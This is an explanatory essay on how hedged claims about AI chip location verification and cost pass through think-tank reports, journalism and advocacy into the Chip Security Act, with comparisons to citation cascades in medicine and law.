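# Citation Cascades in AI Governance: How Speculative Proposals Travel from Research Papers into Legislation

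## What is a citation cascade, and what lies between a research paper and a law?

A citation cascade is a chain of documents in which a claim gains authority through repeated citation, without new evidence. In AI governance, meaning the rules that governments and companies set for artificial intelligence, such a chain can start in a paper that no journal has reviewed and end in a bill before the US Congress.

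In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal for checking which country an exported AI chip is in. In a footnote, the researchers estimated the cost of each server the scheme would need and called their calculations "extremely tentative". In the summary, they put the cost of the whole scheme at less than $1 million, qualified only by the word "likely". That December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which says researchers "have estimated" that less than $1 million would be enough. The CNAS reportgives the figure accurately and cites its source in an endnote, but someone who reads only that report can't tell how rough the estimate was.

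A hop is a step from one document to another that cites or repeats it. A hedge is wording that limits a claim, such as "might", "tentative", a range or a stated condition. Claim strength is how firmly a document states a claim. Most statements about chips fit one of four levels: possible, feasible with open problems, feasible, or already available.

A claim's strength and its hedging can vary independently. CNAS made a hedged claim on the top step when it wrote that the core function for locating chips "could already be available" in a tool from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A single document can also make claims on two different steps. The IAPS researchers concluded that their scheme "seems both feasible and relatively cheap", but the same report listed open questions that someone would have to settle before the scheme became viable. A later author who repeats only the conclusion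 changes the claim, even if the wording is exact.

### Repetition, fair summary and new evidence

A citation can be sound without adding new evidence. A fair summary keeps the scope and strength of the original, so its readers end up about as confident as if they had read the source. Most policy writing consists of summary and would be useless without it. Repetition becomes a problem when it leaves readers more confident than the source would have, or when they count the fifth mention of an estimate as a fifth estimate. If a later work adds evidence, such as a test, measurement or document that the earlier one lacked, more confidence may be reasonable.

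All of these look the same on the page, and one article can contain all of them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a piece of AI policy journalism, keeps the hedges on the IAPS figure, writing that research "suggests" the cost "might" be under a million dollars. But it describes the sum as paying for a "firmware update", a change to the chip's built-in software, whereas IAPS had priced a working system, including servers. The article later cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, well above the original total, and the article does not reconcile the two.

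The same article also adds new evidence. The reporter describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers rented from Google, whereas the IAPS researchers had illustrated their case with signal times between cities. The trial supports the claim that the method can work, but it doesn't support the cost figure. Because a single article can be strong on one claim and weak on another, it makes more sense to trace each claim from one document to the next than to label a whole document careful or careless.

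Counting citations can also mislead because the people behind them overlap. The IAPS researchers thanked Tim Fist, Erich Grunewald, Lennart Heim and Gabriel Kulp. Fist is the first author of the CNAS paper, which acknowledges Grunewald, Heim, Kulp and Onni Aarne of IAPS. His co-author Tao Burga worked on that paper during an IAPS fellowship. Grunewald, who works at IAPS, is also the expert who explains the method to Transformer's readers. This overlap isn't improper, since the field is small and these are the people who know the subject, but it means that agreement among the three documents counts for less than three independent opinions would.

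### From preprint to bill

Nine kinds of document lie along the route from research paper to law. A citation chain often skips some of them or returns to an earlier one. The table shows usual practice, which varies among organizations and congressional offices.

| Document | Who checks it before release | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Website moderators, for subject and form | Yes, with full references |
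| Think-tank working paper | Colleagues and invited readers | Usually |
| Secondary report | Colleagues and invited readers | Usually, often to other reports |
| Press article | An editor | Rarely; links online |
| Advocacy page | The organization's own staff | Sometimes |
| Congressional letter | Staff of the members who sign | Sometimes |
| Testimony | The witness, and often the witness's employer | Often in the written version |
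| Committee report | Committee staff and members; budget analysts for costs | Some |
| Bill | Drafting lawyers, for wording; then members, by amendment and vote | None |

A preprint is a paper made public, often on the website arXiv, before or without review by a journal or conference. The IAPS researchers took one of their ideas, a central register of AI chips, from two 2023 preprints. Their own report is a think-tank paper, which an institute publishes on its own authority. Outside review of such papers mostly consists of feedback from the people thanked at the end, and CNAS names thirteen in its working paper. That paper has more than seventy endnotes, so readers can check its sources. It is also a secondary report, one that mainly restates earlier research, and is presented as a summary of a previous CNAS study with recommendations for policymakers. Because a summary is short, it may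 leave out the original study's caveats.

Journalists work under an editor and link to their sources, and a good outlet declares its interests. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute, whose expert it cites, funds its publisher. Advocacy pages are written to persuade. FDD Action (2026) calls the Chip Security Act, the main bill on locating chips, "necessary", while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the same bill could make American chips less secure. Advocates may also have money at stake. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill, and GeoComply is a location-verification company. The paper's subtitle refers to "Existing Location Verification Technology", presenting the technology as already available.

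The remaining documents are congressional letters and testimony. In a congressional letter, members press an agency or a company to act or to answer questions. Their staff write it, and no outsider has to verify it. Testimony is what a witness tells a committee, first in a written statement and then in person. The main check comes after the statement is released, when members question the witness. Lying to Congress is a crime, but that doesn't cover a forecast that turns out to be too confident.

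When a committee sends a bill onward, it usually publishes an explanatory report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the report on the annual defense bill usually contains reasons for each provision, cost estimates, dissenting views and instructions to agencies. The other members of the chamber do not debate or amend this text. The instructions are not binding, but officials generally treat them as orders from Congress. A sentence from a think-tank paper that reaches a committee report can therefore change what an agency does without coming to a vote. The bill has no notes, so readers cannot tell from its wording alone where an idea came from.

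### Export controls and the three proposals

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. According to CNAS, the US Department of Commerce imposed sweeping restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, it tightened them and began to require licenses for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on, and in December 2024 it widened the restrictions again. The controls are not a complete ban. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, the government allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case. FDD Action noted in March that the rules bar the newer Blackwell generation.

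The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces these rules. One of its main tools is the Entity List, a register of blacklisted organizations that exporters check their buyers against. According to CNAS, a smuggler can easily evade the list by setting up a shell company, which takes a few thousand dollars and some hours or days, while investigators can need years to expose the company and list it. In one case, which CNAS took from the news site The Information, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Transformer reports that BIS has very limited resources for catching such schemes.

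Location verification is meant to close that gap by checking which country or area a chip is in after the sale. In the most discussed version, delay-based or "ping-based" verification, a landmark server at a known place exchanges timed signals with the chip. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip cannot be far away, but a slow one proves much less because traffic and indirect routes also cause delay. Regulators could use this to spot chips that have moved, or to decide where to send investigators. Some supporters hope for looser rules in return. CNAS, for example, suggested that chips with secure location verification should get licenses more readily for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. CNAS classes the technique as a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware to help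 enforce or verify a rule.

Compute thresholds address another problem, which is deciding which AI models a law should cover. A compute threshold is a number of computing operations above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but people can count the operations that go into training it. A threshold lets lawmakers apply the duty to only the largest projects. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used thresholds to decide who had to report to the government. CNAS observed about export controls that a given dangerous capability takes less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. The same applies to compute thresholds, so a fixed number goes out of date.

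A threshold relies on developers being honest about how much computation went into a model. Training attestation is technical proof, given to an outsider, of how a developer trained a model, for instance on what data or with how much computation. In one approach that CNAS describes, meters on the chip would record operations, power use and data transfer, and a protected area of the processor would authenticate the readings. The developer could then show that it had followed a rule without handing over its code or data. The meters would have to resist tampering by the chips' owners, and CNAS says that current commercial designs generally cannot withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Bills call a related idea "workload verification".

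### What a bill contains, and how it gets passed

The operative provisions of a US bill are the parts with legal effect. They impose duties, usually with the word "shall", or grant powers, usually with "may". Bills can also contain findings, which are the facts Congress gives as its reasons for acting, and "sense of Congress" sections, which express an opinion. Neither imposes a duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019), a "sense of Congress" section has no force of law even after the bill containing it becomes law. Agencies still pay attention to these sections because Congress may turn an opinion into a requirement if they ignore it.

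The Chip Security Act contains both non-binding and operative language. It was introduced in the Senate on May 8, 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and in the House a week later. In the House text, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025), the sense of Congress is that security mechanisms "will improve" compliance with export law and "may help" to detect smuggling. Neither phrase creates an obligation. A later operative provision would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". A hedge in a research report expresses uncertainty about a claim, but a hedge in an operative provision limits what an official has to do, and a company that dislikes the rule can argue over the wording in court.

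Few bills pass on their own, so members of Congress look for a vehicle, a larger bill that is likely to become law and can include theirs. This is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces every year. The Congressional Research Service counted 64 consecutive fiscal years with an NDAA up to 2025, and President Trump signed the next one in December 2025. That act ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The final stage can be quick. In 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, the armed services committees released the agreed text on December 7 and the House passed it on December 11. Few members could have examined the technical assumptions behind any one provision in four days, so most of the scrutiny has to happen earlier, in committee.

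The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Its sources expected the Senate's version of the NDAA to include all three. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, called Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

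Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill (the NDAA). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious and put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. One recent reason for caution is that negotiators dropped a proposal to override state AI laws from the NDAA in 2025 even though the president wanted it, as MeriTalk reported.

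## How have citation cascades been measured in other fields?

In medicine, researchers have mapped citation cascades paper by paper. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through papers from 1992 to 2007. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce and are damaged by beta amyloid, a protein that injures the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles presented this as likely or established.

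Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed for English-language papers that might mention the claim and checked 766 of them. He found 242 that addressed it, with 675 citations on that point. He noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim, marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and used the citations to link the papers into a network. A colleague checked his reading of 17 percent of the papers, including every one with experimental data.

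Ten papers reported experiments directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. In three of the neglected papers, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. Other researchers omitted these results without publishing a rebuttal.

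Two of the six contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the four favored ones, so rivalry doesn't explain the neglect. The laboratory's members never again cited one of those two, though they cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times. They may not have done this on purpose. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on bias in research, a specialist in children's language problems admits to leaving a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite knowing the findings and having worked with the people who published them.

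Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for the growth of a belief through papers that contain no data on it. He measured it by counting citation paths, the routes a reader could take from paper to paper by following references. If fifty papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they add 200 paths to the same four sets of data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The contrary view had 28 paths. Four review articles by a single research group lay on 95 percent of all paths.

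Invention covers several ways of creating a fact through citation alone. For instance, one research group suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the muscle. Later authors cited the group for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. Nine of the 37 citations supporting that statement led to papers that did not address the order of events. In other cases, authors listed conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Three papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although its researchers had found no beta amyloid in three of their five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

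The cascade also reached people who decide how to spend public money. Greenberg used freedom-of-information law to request 27 grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or invention. The applicants cited experimental data 23 times and acknowledged contrary findings in only one of those citations. One applicant gave the early build-up of the protein as a reason for funding the work, citing a paper in which it was only a hypothesis.

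Greenberg studied belief in the claim and ran no experiments on whether it was true. He chose the case because it mattered to patients, so it can't show how common such cascades are, and he noted that many cascades rest on sound data. A simulation supports his explanation of this one. He altered the network so that authors who made the claim also acknowledged equivalent contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities, by a method similar to how search engines rank web pages.

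### A five-sentence letter about opioids

A cascade can also begin with an accurate statement that loses its conditions. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic drug, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. Their conclusion covered medical patients with no history of addiction and referred to drug use in hospitals. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", left out both conditions.

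*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 publications that cited the 1980 letter. Two reviewers independently judged how each publication presented it. Of the 608, 439 (72.2 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the patients it described were in the hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

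The figure for citations that omit the hospital setting is the more revealing one, because an author writing about brief hospital treatment could fairly cite the letter for a low rate of addiction, but the letter doesn't support prescribing opioids for years of back pain. Jick later said so in an interview carried by R&D World. Citations rose sharply after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 example that describes pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The journal added a warning to the letter in 2017, thirty-seven years after publishing it.

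Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" this pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. A count of citations can't establish that, because it records what authors wrote, not why doctors prescribed opioids. OxyContin's manufacturer also contributed, and pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. The Association of Health Care Journalists called the blame placed on the letter partly supposition. CBS News dropped the researchers' hedge and told readers that the letter "helped seed a nationwide epidemic" by convincing doctors that opioids were safer than they are.

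### From a magazine article to the Supreme Court

In *Frightening and High*, Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced a citation cascade that ended in law. A figure for how often sex offenders commit new crimes passed from a popular magazine to a government manual, then to a legal brief, and then to two opinions by Justice Anthony Kennedy of the US Supreme Court.

| Document | Claim about reoffending | Source given |
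|---|---|---|
| *Psychology Today* article, 1986 | "as many as 80%" of untreated offenders commit more offenses after prison | None |
| Justice Department manual for treating offenders in prison, 1988 | The 80 percent figure | The magazine article |
| Solicitor General's brief in *McKune v. Lile* | The 80 percent figure | The manual |
| *McKune v. Lile*, 2002 | The rate for untreated offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" | The manual |
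| *Smith v. Doe*, 2003 | The risk posed by sex offenders is "frightening and high" | *McKune v. Lile* |
| Iowa Supreme Court, 2005 | The risk is "frightening and high", as "numerous authorities" have acknowledged | *Smith v. Doe* |

Nobody in this chain added any data. The magazine's lead author was a counselor who ran a treatment program in an Oregon prison, and he used the figure to contrast untreated offenders with those who completed his program. According to its preface, the manual gives its authors' views and not necessarily the department's. In *McKune*, Kennedy kept the words "untreated", "estimated" and "as high as". The Court's opinion in *Smith*, which upheld Alaska's public registry of offenders, omitted all three and applied the claim to sex offenders in general. The Iowa judges referred to numerous authorities but cited only *Smith*. Ellman and Ellman found the phrase "frightening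 and high" in 91 judicial opinions.

The figure was also far too high. Ellman and Ellman compared it with a 2014 analysis that pooled 21 studies of nearly 8,000 offenders. Among offenders rated high-risk on a standard test, about 20 percent committed a new sex offense within five years and 32 percent within fifteen. Among low-risk offenders, about 5 percent did so within fifteen years. These studies counted only charges or convictions, so they miss unreported crimes, but the 80 percent figure was not based on any data. According to Reason's *'I'm Appalled,' Says Source of Phony Number*, the man who supplied the figure is unhappy with how lawmakers and judges have used it.

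A second phrase got into the text of a law. At a 1998 conference, a Texas state senator claimed that sex offenders are the least likely criminals to be cured and the most likely to reoffend, introducing the claim with "I like to say". The Justice Department published the speeches with a note that they did not necessarily reflect its views. The Solicitor General then quoted the senator's words to the U.S. Supreme Court as the department's, without naming the senator. The preamble to Jessica's Law, a California measure that restricted where offenders could live, attributed the words to a Justice Department "report". A preamble imposes no duty, but California's Supreme Court later repeated the attribution when it described the law.

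Once a court has adopted a claim, lawyers can cite the court as evidence. FJI's *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders* describes a later Supreme Court case in which a lawyer defending North Carolina's ban on sex offenders using social media told the justices that "this court has recognized" the offenders' high rate of reoffending.

### How often authors misquote their sources

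Greenberg, Leung and the Ellmans all picked striking cases. To estimate how often ordinary citations are inaccurate, other researchers have pooled many smaller studies that compare a sample of citations with the cited works. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations were inaccurate. In this research, a "quotation" means any claim that an author attributes to a source. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, estimated 14.5 percent. Much of the gap comes from how errors were counted. Earlier researchers had often divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors may quote one reference several times.

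The latest estimate lies between the two. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found errors in 16.9 percent. Major errors, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all, occurred in 8.0 percent of all quotations. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s and is only slightly lower in prestigious journals. A post about Greenberg's study on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, contains such an error, as it says the muscle claim concerned Alzheimer's patients.

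The chance of an error grows with the length of the chain. If 8 percent of hops contained a major error, and errors were independent, a chain of five hops would have about a 34 percent chance of containing at least one. This is only an illustration, because most of the 46 studies covered journal research articles. Researchers have rarely checked reviews, editorials or reports published outside journals, although one of the 46 studies looked at mental health policy documents. The rate for think-tank papers could be higher or lower.

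These rates also miss much of what matters in policy. A reviewer might not count changing "might cost" to "would cost" as an error, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that a count of right and wrong quotations doesn't capture subtle differences in meaning well.

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar gave the best-known account of that process in *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's time observing scientists at the Salk Institute in California. They sorted scientific statements into five types, from least to most established: speculations; tentative claims; statements that still carry a qualifier, such as who reported them; plain statements of fact, as in a textbook; and facts so familiar that specialists no longer bother to state them. They called the qualifiers modalities. For example, "Researchers have estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million" loses its modality when it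 is shortened to "the system would cost less than $1 million."

Latour and Woolgar did not treat the loss of a modality, or qualifier, as a mistake. Scientists try to get their claims accepted without qualifiers, rivals try to put them back, and a field that never dropped any could not build on its results. A missing qualifier is therefore a reason to look for the work that justified removing it. No such work was done between *McKune* and *Smith*.

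### A precedent in AI policy

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed an AI policy paper's citations on biological weapons, roughly as the Ellmans had done for the Supreme Court. In that paper, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had argued that some highly capable AI models would be too dangerous to open-source, meaning to release for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn asked whether the cited works showed that a chatbot gives an attacker help that the internet or a textbook does not, and whether a lack of information is what stops attackers.

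Many of the citations led back to one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and received relevant information. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots made any difference. The policy paper cites this experiment twice, and 1a3orn found it again in a report from the Center for AI Safety and in two other documents that the policy paper also cites. One of those two documents leaves open whether chatbots teach dangerous topics better than search engines do, and calls the risks "still largely speculative". The remaining support came mostly from AI companies. Anthropic had tested its models with biosecurity experts and judged the added risk small but growing. 1a3orn considered this weak evidence because the company had not published its data.

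1a3orn concluded that the policy paper "vastly misrepresents the state of the evidence", which drew long replies. The most damaging reply was that the paper concerned future models. A footnote in it disclaims any view that existing models are too risky, so a lack of evidence about the chatbots of 2023 does not refute it. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction deserved more attention, but said the paper's policy advice applied much sooner than its predictions. A researcher who worked on a follow-up experiment, which also lacked a comparison with search engines, agreed that including one would have made it more rigorous and that the experiment did not show a significant increase in risk from current models, but maintained that later models would act as inexpensive expert tutors. Others argued that biosecurity researchers have good reason to keep their most worrying evidence private, so readers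 cannot find it by tracing footnotes.

1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had funded most of the groups in the chain, might have been paying for the answer it wanted. An employee of one funded organization replied that grantees generally choose their own projects. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where a researcher argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making such weapons. A common funder, like the overlapping authors in the research on locating chips, makes papers less independent of one another but does not show bad faith.

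The debate lacked a better experiment. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion of the post on another forum, one participant reported that two research organizations, RAND and Gryphon Scientific, were already writing up a trial with an internet-only comparison group. The argument was about the evidence available in 2023, so it does not settle the question for the much stronger models of 2026.

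### Tracing a policy claim

These studies suggest a procedure for claims about AI governance. The first step is to choose a single claim, specific enough that two readers would agree on whether a document makes it. "Location verification works" is too vague, because one writer may mean that timed signals can show a chip is within a certain distance of a server, and another that a cheap update could locate every chip already sold.

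The next task is to list every document that states the claim, including those that dispute it. 1a3orn worked backward from one paper's footnotes, which is a good way to find weak support but a poor way to find evidence the paper omits. Greenberg found the six neglected experiments because he searched the whole literature. Policy documents also require a search by wording and date, since many lack footnotes. Even a full set of references can leave out an intermediate source. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with authors who learn about a work from an intermediate paper and then cite only the original. Where the link between two documents is a guess, the record should mark it as one. Ellman and Ellman did this when they wrote that Kennedy "likely" found the manual through the Solicitor General's brief.

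For each document, the record should then include the source it cites, its exact wording and any data it adds. *Micropublications* proposes a standard digital format for scientific claims with the same aim of letting readers trace a statement to its supporting data and methods. The exact wording shows how widely a claim is said to apply, as well as how confidently it is stated. In the opioid case, most authors who cited the letter didn't mention that the patients were hospitalized, which misled readers more than a wrong number would have. The record should also include any authors, advisers and funders that the documents share.

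Once the wording has been collected, a reader can grade the strength of each claim on the four steps from "possible" to "already available" and note hedges separately. If a claim moves up a step in a later document, the reader can check whether that document adds evidence or cites evidence that had appeared in the meantime. If it does neither, the extra confidence came from repetition. Grading takes judgment, so printing the original words beside each grade lets others check it. In seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled, the researchers reported how well their raters agreed, and the average was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

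A claim can spread by repetition and still be right, and companies or agencies may hold unpublished test results. The last step is therefore to look for trials and measurements that appeared after the claim spread, and compare them with the results promised in the earlier documents.

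## What did the first research on chip location verification claim?

The claims that locating AI chips is feasible and that it would cost less than $1 million both come from a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for IAPS. Brass and Aarne adapted the method from research on cloud computing, where customers want to know which country holds their data. For the security of the chips themselves, they relied on research from January 2024, some of it Aarne's own. That research was a response to a US government question about a different subject.

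### An official question about training

The US tightened its chip controls in October 2023 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the second of seven questions to the public, BIS asked for technical ways to keep restricted chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train a powerful AI model. Chips with such a limit might then be exempt from the restrictions. BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips that would have fast connections to one another but, in at least one direction, could exchange no more than one gigabyte a second with anything outside. Its owner could train small and medium models but would struggle to link many such products into a supercomputer.

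Officials wanted proposals that would be hard to get around, with estimates of the time and money needed to bring them to market. They did not ask how to tell where a chip is, or suggest that a solution already existed. They took comments on the whole rule from October 25, 2023, to January 18, 2024, and received 41.

On the last day of that period, the research institute RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle repeats the heading of the government's question almost word for word. The researchers wrote in the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, that controls built into chips "have the potential to help achieve" American goals for AI. They described attacks that might defeat such controls, along with possible defenses, and discussed two mechanisms that "could limit"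 what buyers do with their chips. This is a claim of possibility on the four-step scale of claim strength. RAND issued the 81-page study as a working paper, a format its researchers use to share early results and invite informal comments before any formal peer review.

Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers had gone further ten days earlier, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). They wrote that much of what their proposals required was "already widely deployed" on chips, including the most advanced AI chips. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But the three researchers also wrote that these technologies needed hardening before anyone could rely on them to enforce export controls. They estimated that leading firms could make the hardware secure enough with 18 months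 to four years of work.

The first research proposed introducing the controls in stages. Firmware updates would come first, as an extra precaution on chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely. Later chips would show visible signs if someone tampered with them, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Chips after that would resist tampering altogether. Meanwhile, the government could offer a public prize for finding security weaknesses in existing chips.

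"Already widely deployed" therefore referred to the components. The researchers considered a control that could withstand a determined smuggler feasible, but with problems still to solve. Both statements appear close together in the CNAS report's summary. CNAS (2024) announced the report as a collaboration with IAPS and published it itself rather than in a journal.

Others also changed the meaning of the government's question a little when they cited it. Aarne, Fist and Withers told chip companies that the United States had "signaled interest in on-chip governance", and cited the question as their source. That is a reasonable reading, since officials had asked for hardware solutions, although only for limits on training. Brass and Aarne cite the same passage in a footnote to the words "current export controls", but the passage is a list of questions to the public and doesn't contain the controls.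 The footnote matches the one in the CNAS report down to the punctuation, so Aarne probably carried it over from one report to the other, even though it no longer fit the text. No claim about location depends on it.

### Timing a reply

The CNAS report discusses location verification among other uses of on-chip controls, and Brass and Aarne wrote a separate report on it. They compared three ways to locate a chip and rejected two of them for owners with a strong reason to cheat, because outsiders can fake the signals. One uses the chip's GPS position, accurate to within a few meters, and the other uses a list of nearby cell towers and wireless networks, accurate to within a few hundred meters. They cite a test in which researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting anything. GPS signals also may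 not reach a chip inside a data center.

The third way is to time the chip's replies. This is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but the result is hard to fake because it depends on a physical limit.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and stores it in a protected part of the hardware. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge that only a holder of the key can answer, and times the reply. If someone copied the key out of the chip, another machine could answer in its place, so the timing is reliable only if the hardware protects the key. Brass and Aarne refer readers to the CNAS report on that point, with its estimate of 18 months to four years. They thought the security modules already on Nvidia and AMD chips "could likely" be used for this after a firmware update.

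The rest is arithmetic. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D between the chip and the server, in kilometers, is

D = 200 × T

The server can time the round trip on its own clock and halve the result, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock. The limit holds even if one leg of the trip is slower than the other, because the signal still has to cover the distance twice. Any delay makes D larger, so D can't be less than the true distance as long as nothing on the route is faster than fiber.

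Brass and Aarne illustrated this with average signal travel times between data centers, supplied by the company WonderNetwork. In their first example, a Japanese company buys a restricted chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. China is farther away than that, so the chip is almost certainly not there. In their second example, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometers, a radius that covers Japan and most of China. Regulators can't rule out China, so they have a reason to investigate.

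Tokyo is actually about 400 kilometers from Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,360. A signal through fiber needs at least 6.8 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Osaka, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply as quickly as the one in Tokyo over an ordinary connection. But China's nearest territory, a remote corner by the Russian and North Korean borders, is only about 960 kilometers from Osaka, and a reply just 0.2 milliseconds slower would have produced a circle that touched it. Part of North Korea is inside the circle, but the researchers dismissed it as a possible location because the country has so little connection to the internet.

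The printed calculation multiplies milliseconds by 200,000, the speed in kilometers per second, when it should use 200, the speed in kilometers per millisecond. As written, it would allow the chip in Tokyo to be 933,000 kilometers away. The printed answers are correct and the error doesn't affect the argument, but nobody who read the draft caught it.

### Finding a chip and ruling out a country

Each server gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. With enough well-placed servers, researchers have brought the median error below ten kilometers. A regulator who could do this worldwide might track down stolen chips, or notice a large cluster that could be training a model. Brass and Aarne call locating chips worldwide the General Geolocation Problem, and they left it unsolved.

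Delay on the internet is a poor guide to distance. In one example, data going from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm, Munich, and Stockholm again, traveling 11,050 kilometers to a destination 7,500 kilometers away. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip that took 356 milliseconds to answer a server in Seoul could be anywhere on Earth.

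Catching smuggled chips requires less, because a regulator only has to know whether a chip could be in a restricted country. The researchers call this the Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem. A fast reply rules out that possibility. A slow reply is inconclusive, but slowing replies on purpose, the easiest way to interfere, makes the chip look more suspicious. Brass and Aarne thought this narrower feature was "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible".

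It also needs fewer servers. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are so far from China and Russia that several servers in each would probably be enough. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each big city or district. Based on what they called initial investigations, Brass and Aarne estimated that the world would need "several dozen" servers at most. Verification would still be difficult near borders. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 kilometers from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a server in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the one-way time was under half a millisecond.

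### Honest chips that fail and dishonest chips that pass

Radio and laser signals travel through air and space at close to 300 kilometers a millisecond, faster than signals in fiber. A regulator worried about such connections could use 300 instead of 200 in the formula. No technology could then beat the limit, but many legitimate chips would fail the check. After "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real timings, Brass and Aarne expected failures quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They did not include the data, so this figure is about as rough as their cost estimate.

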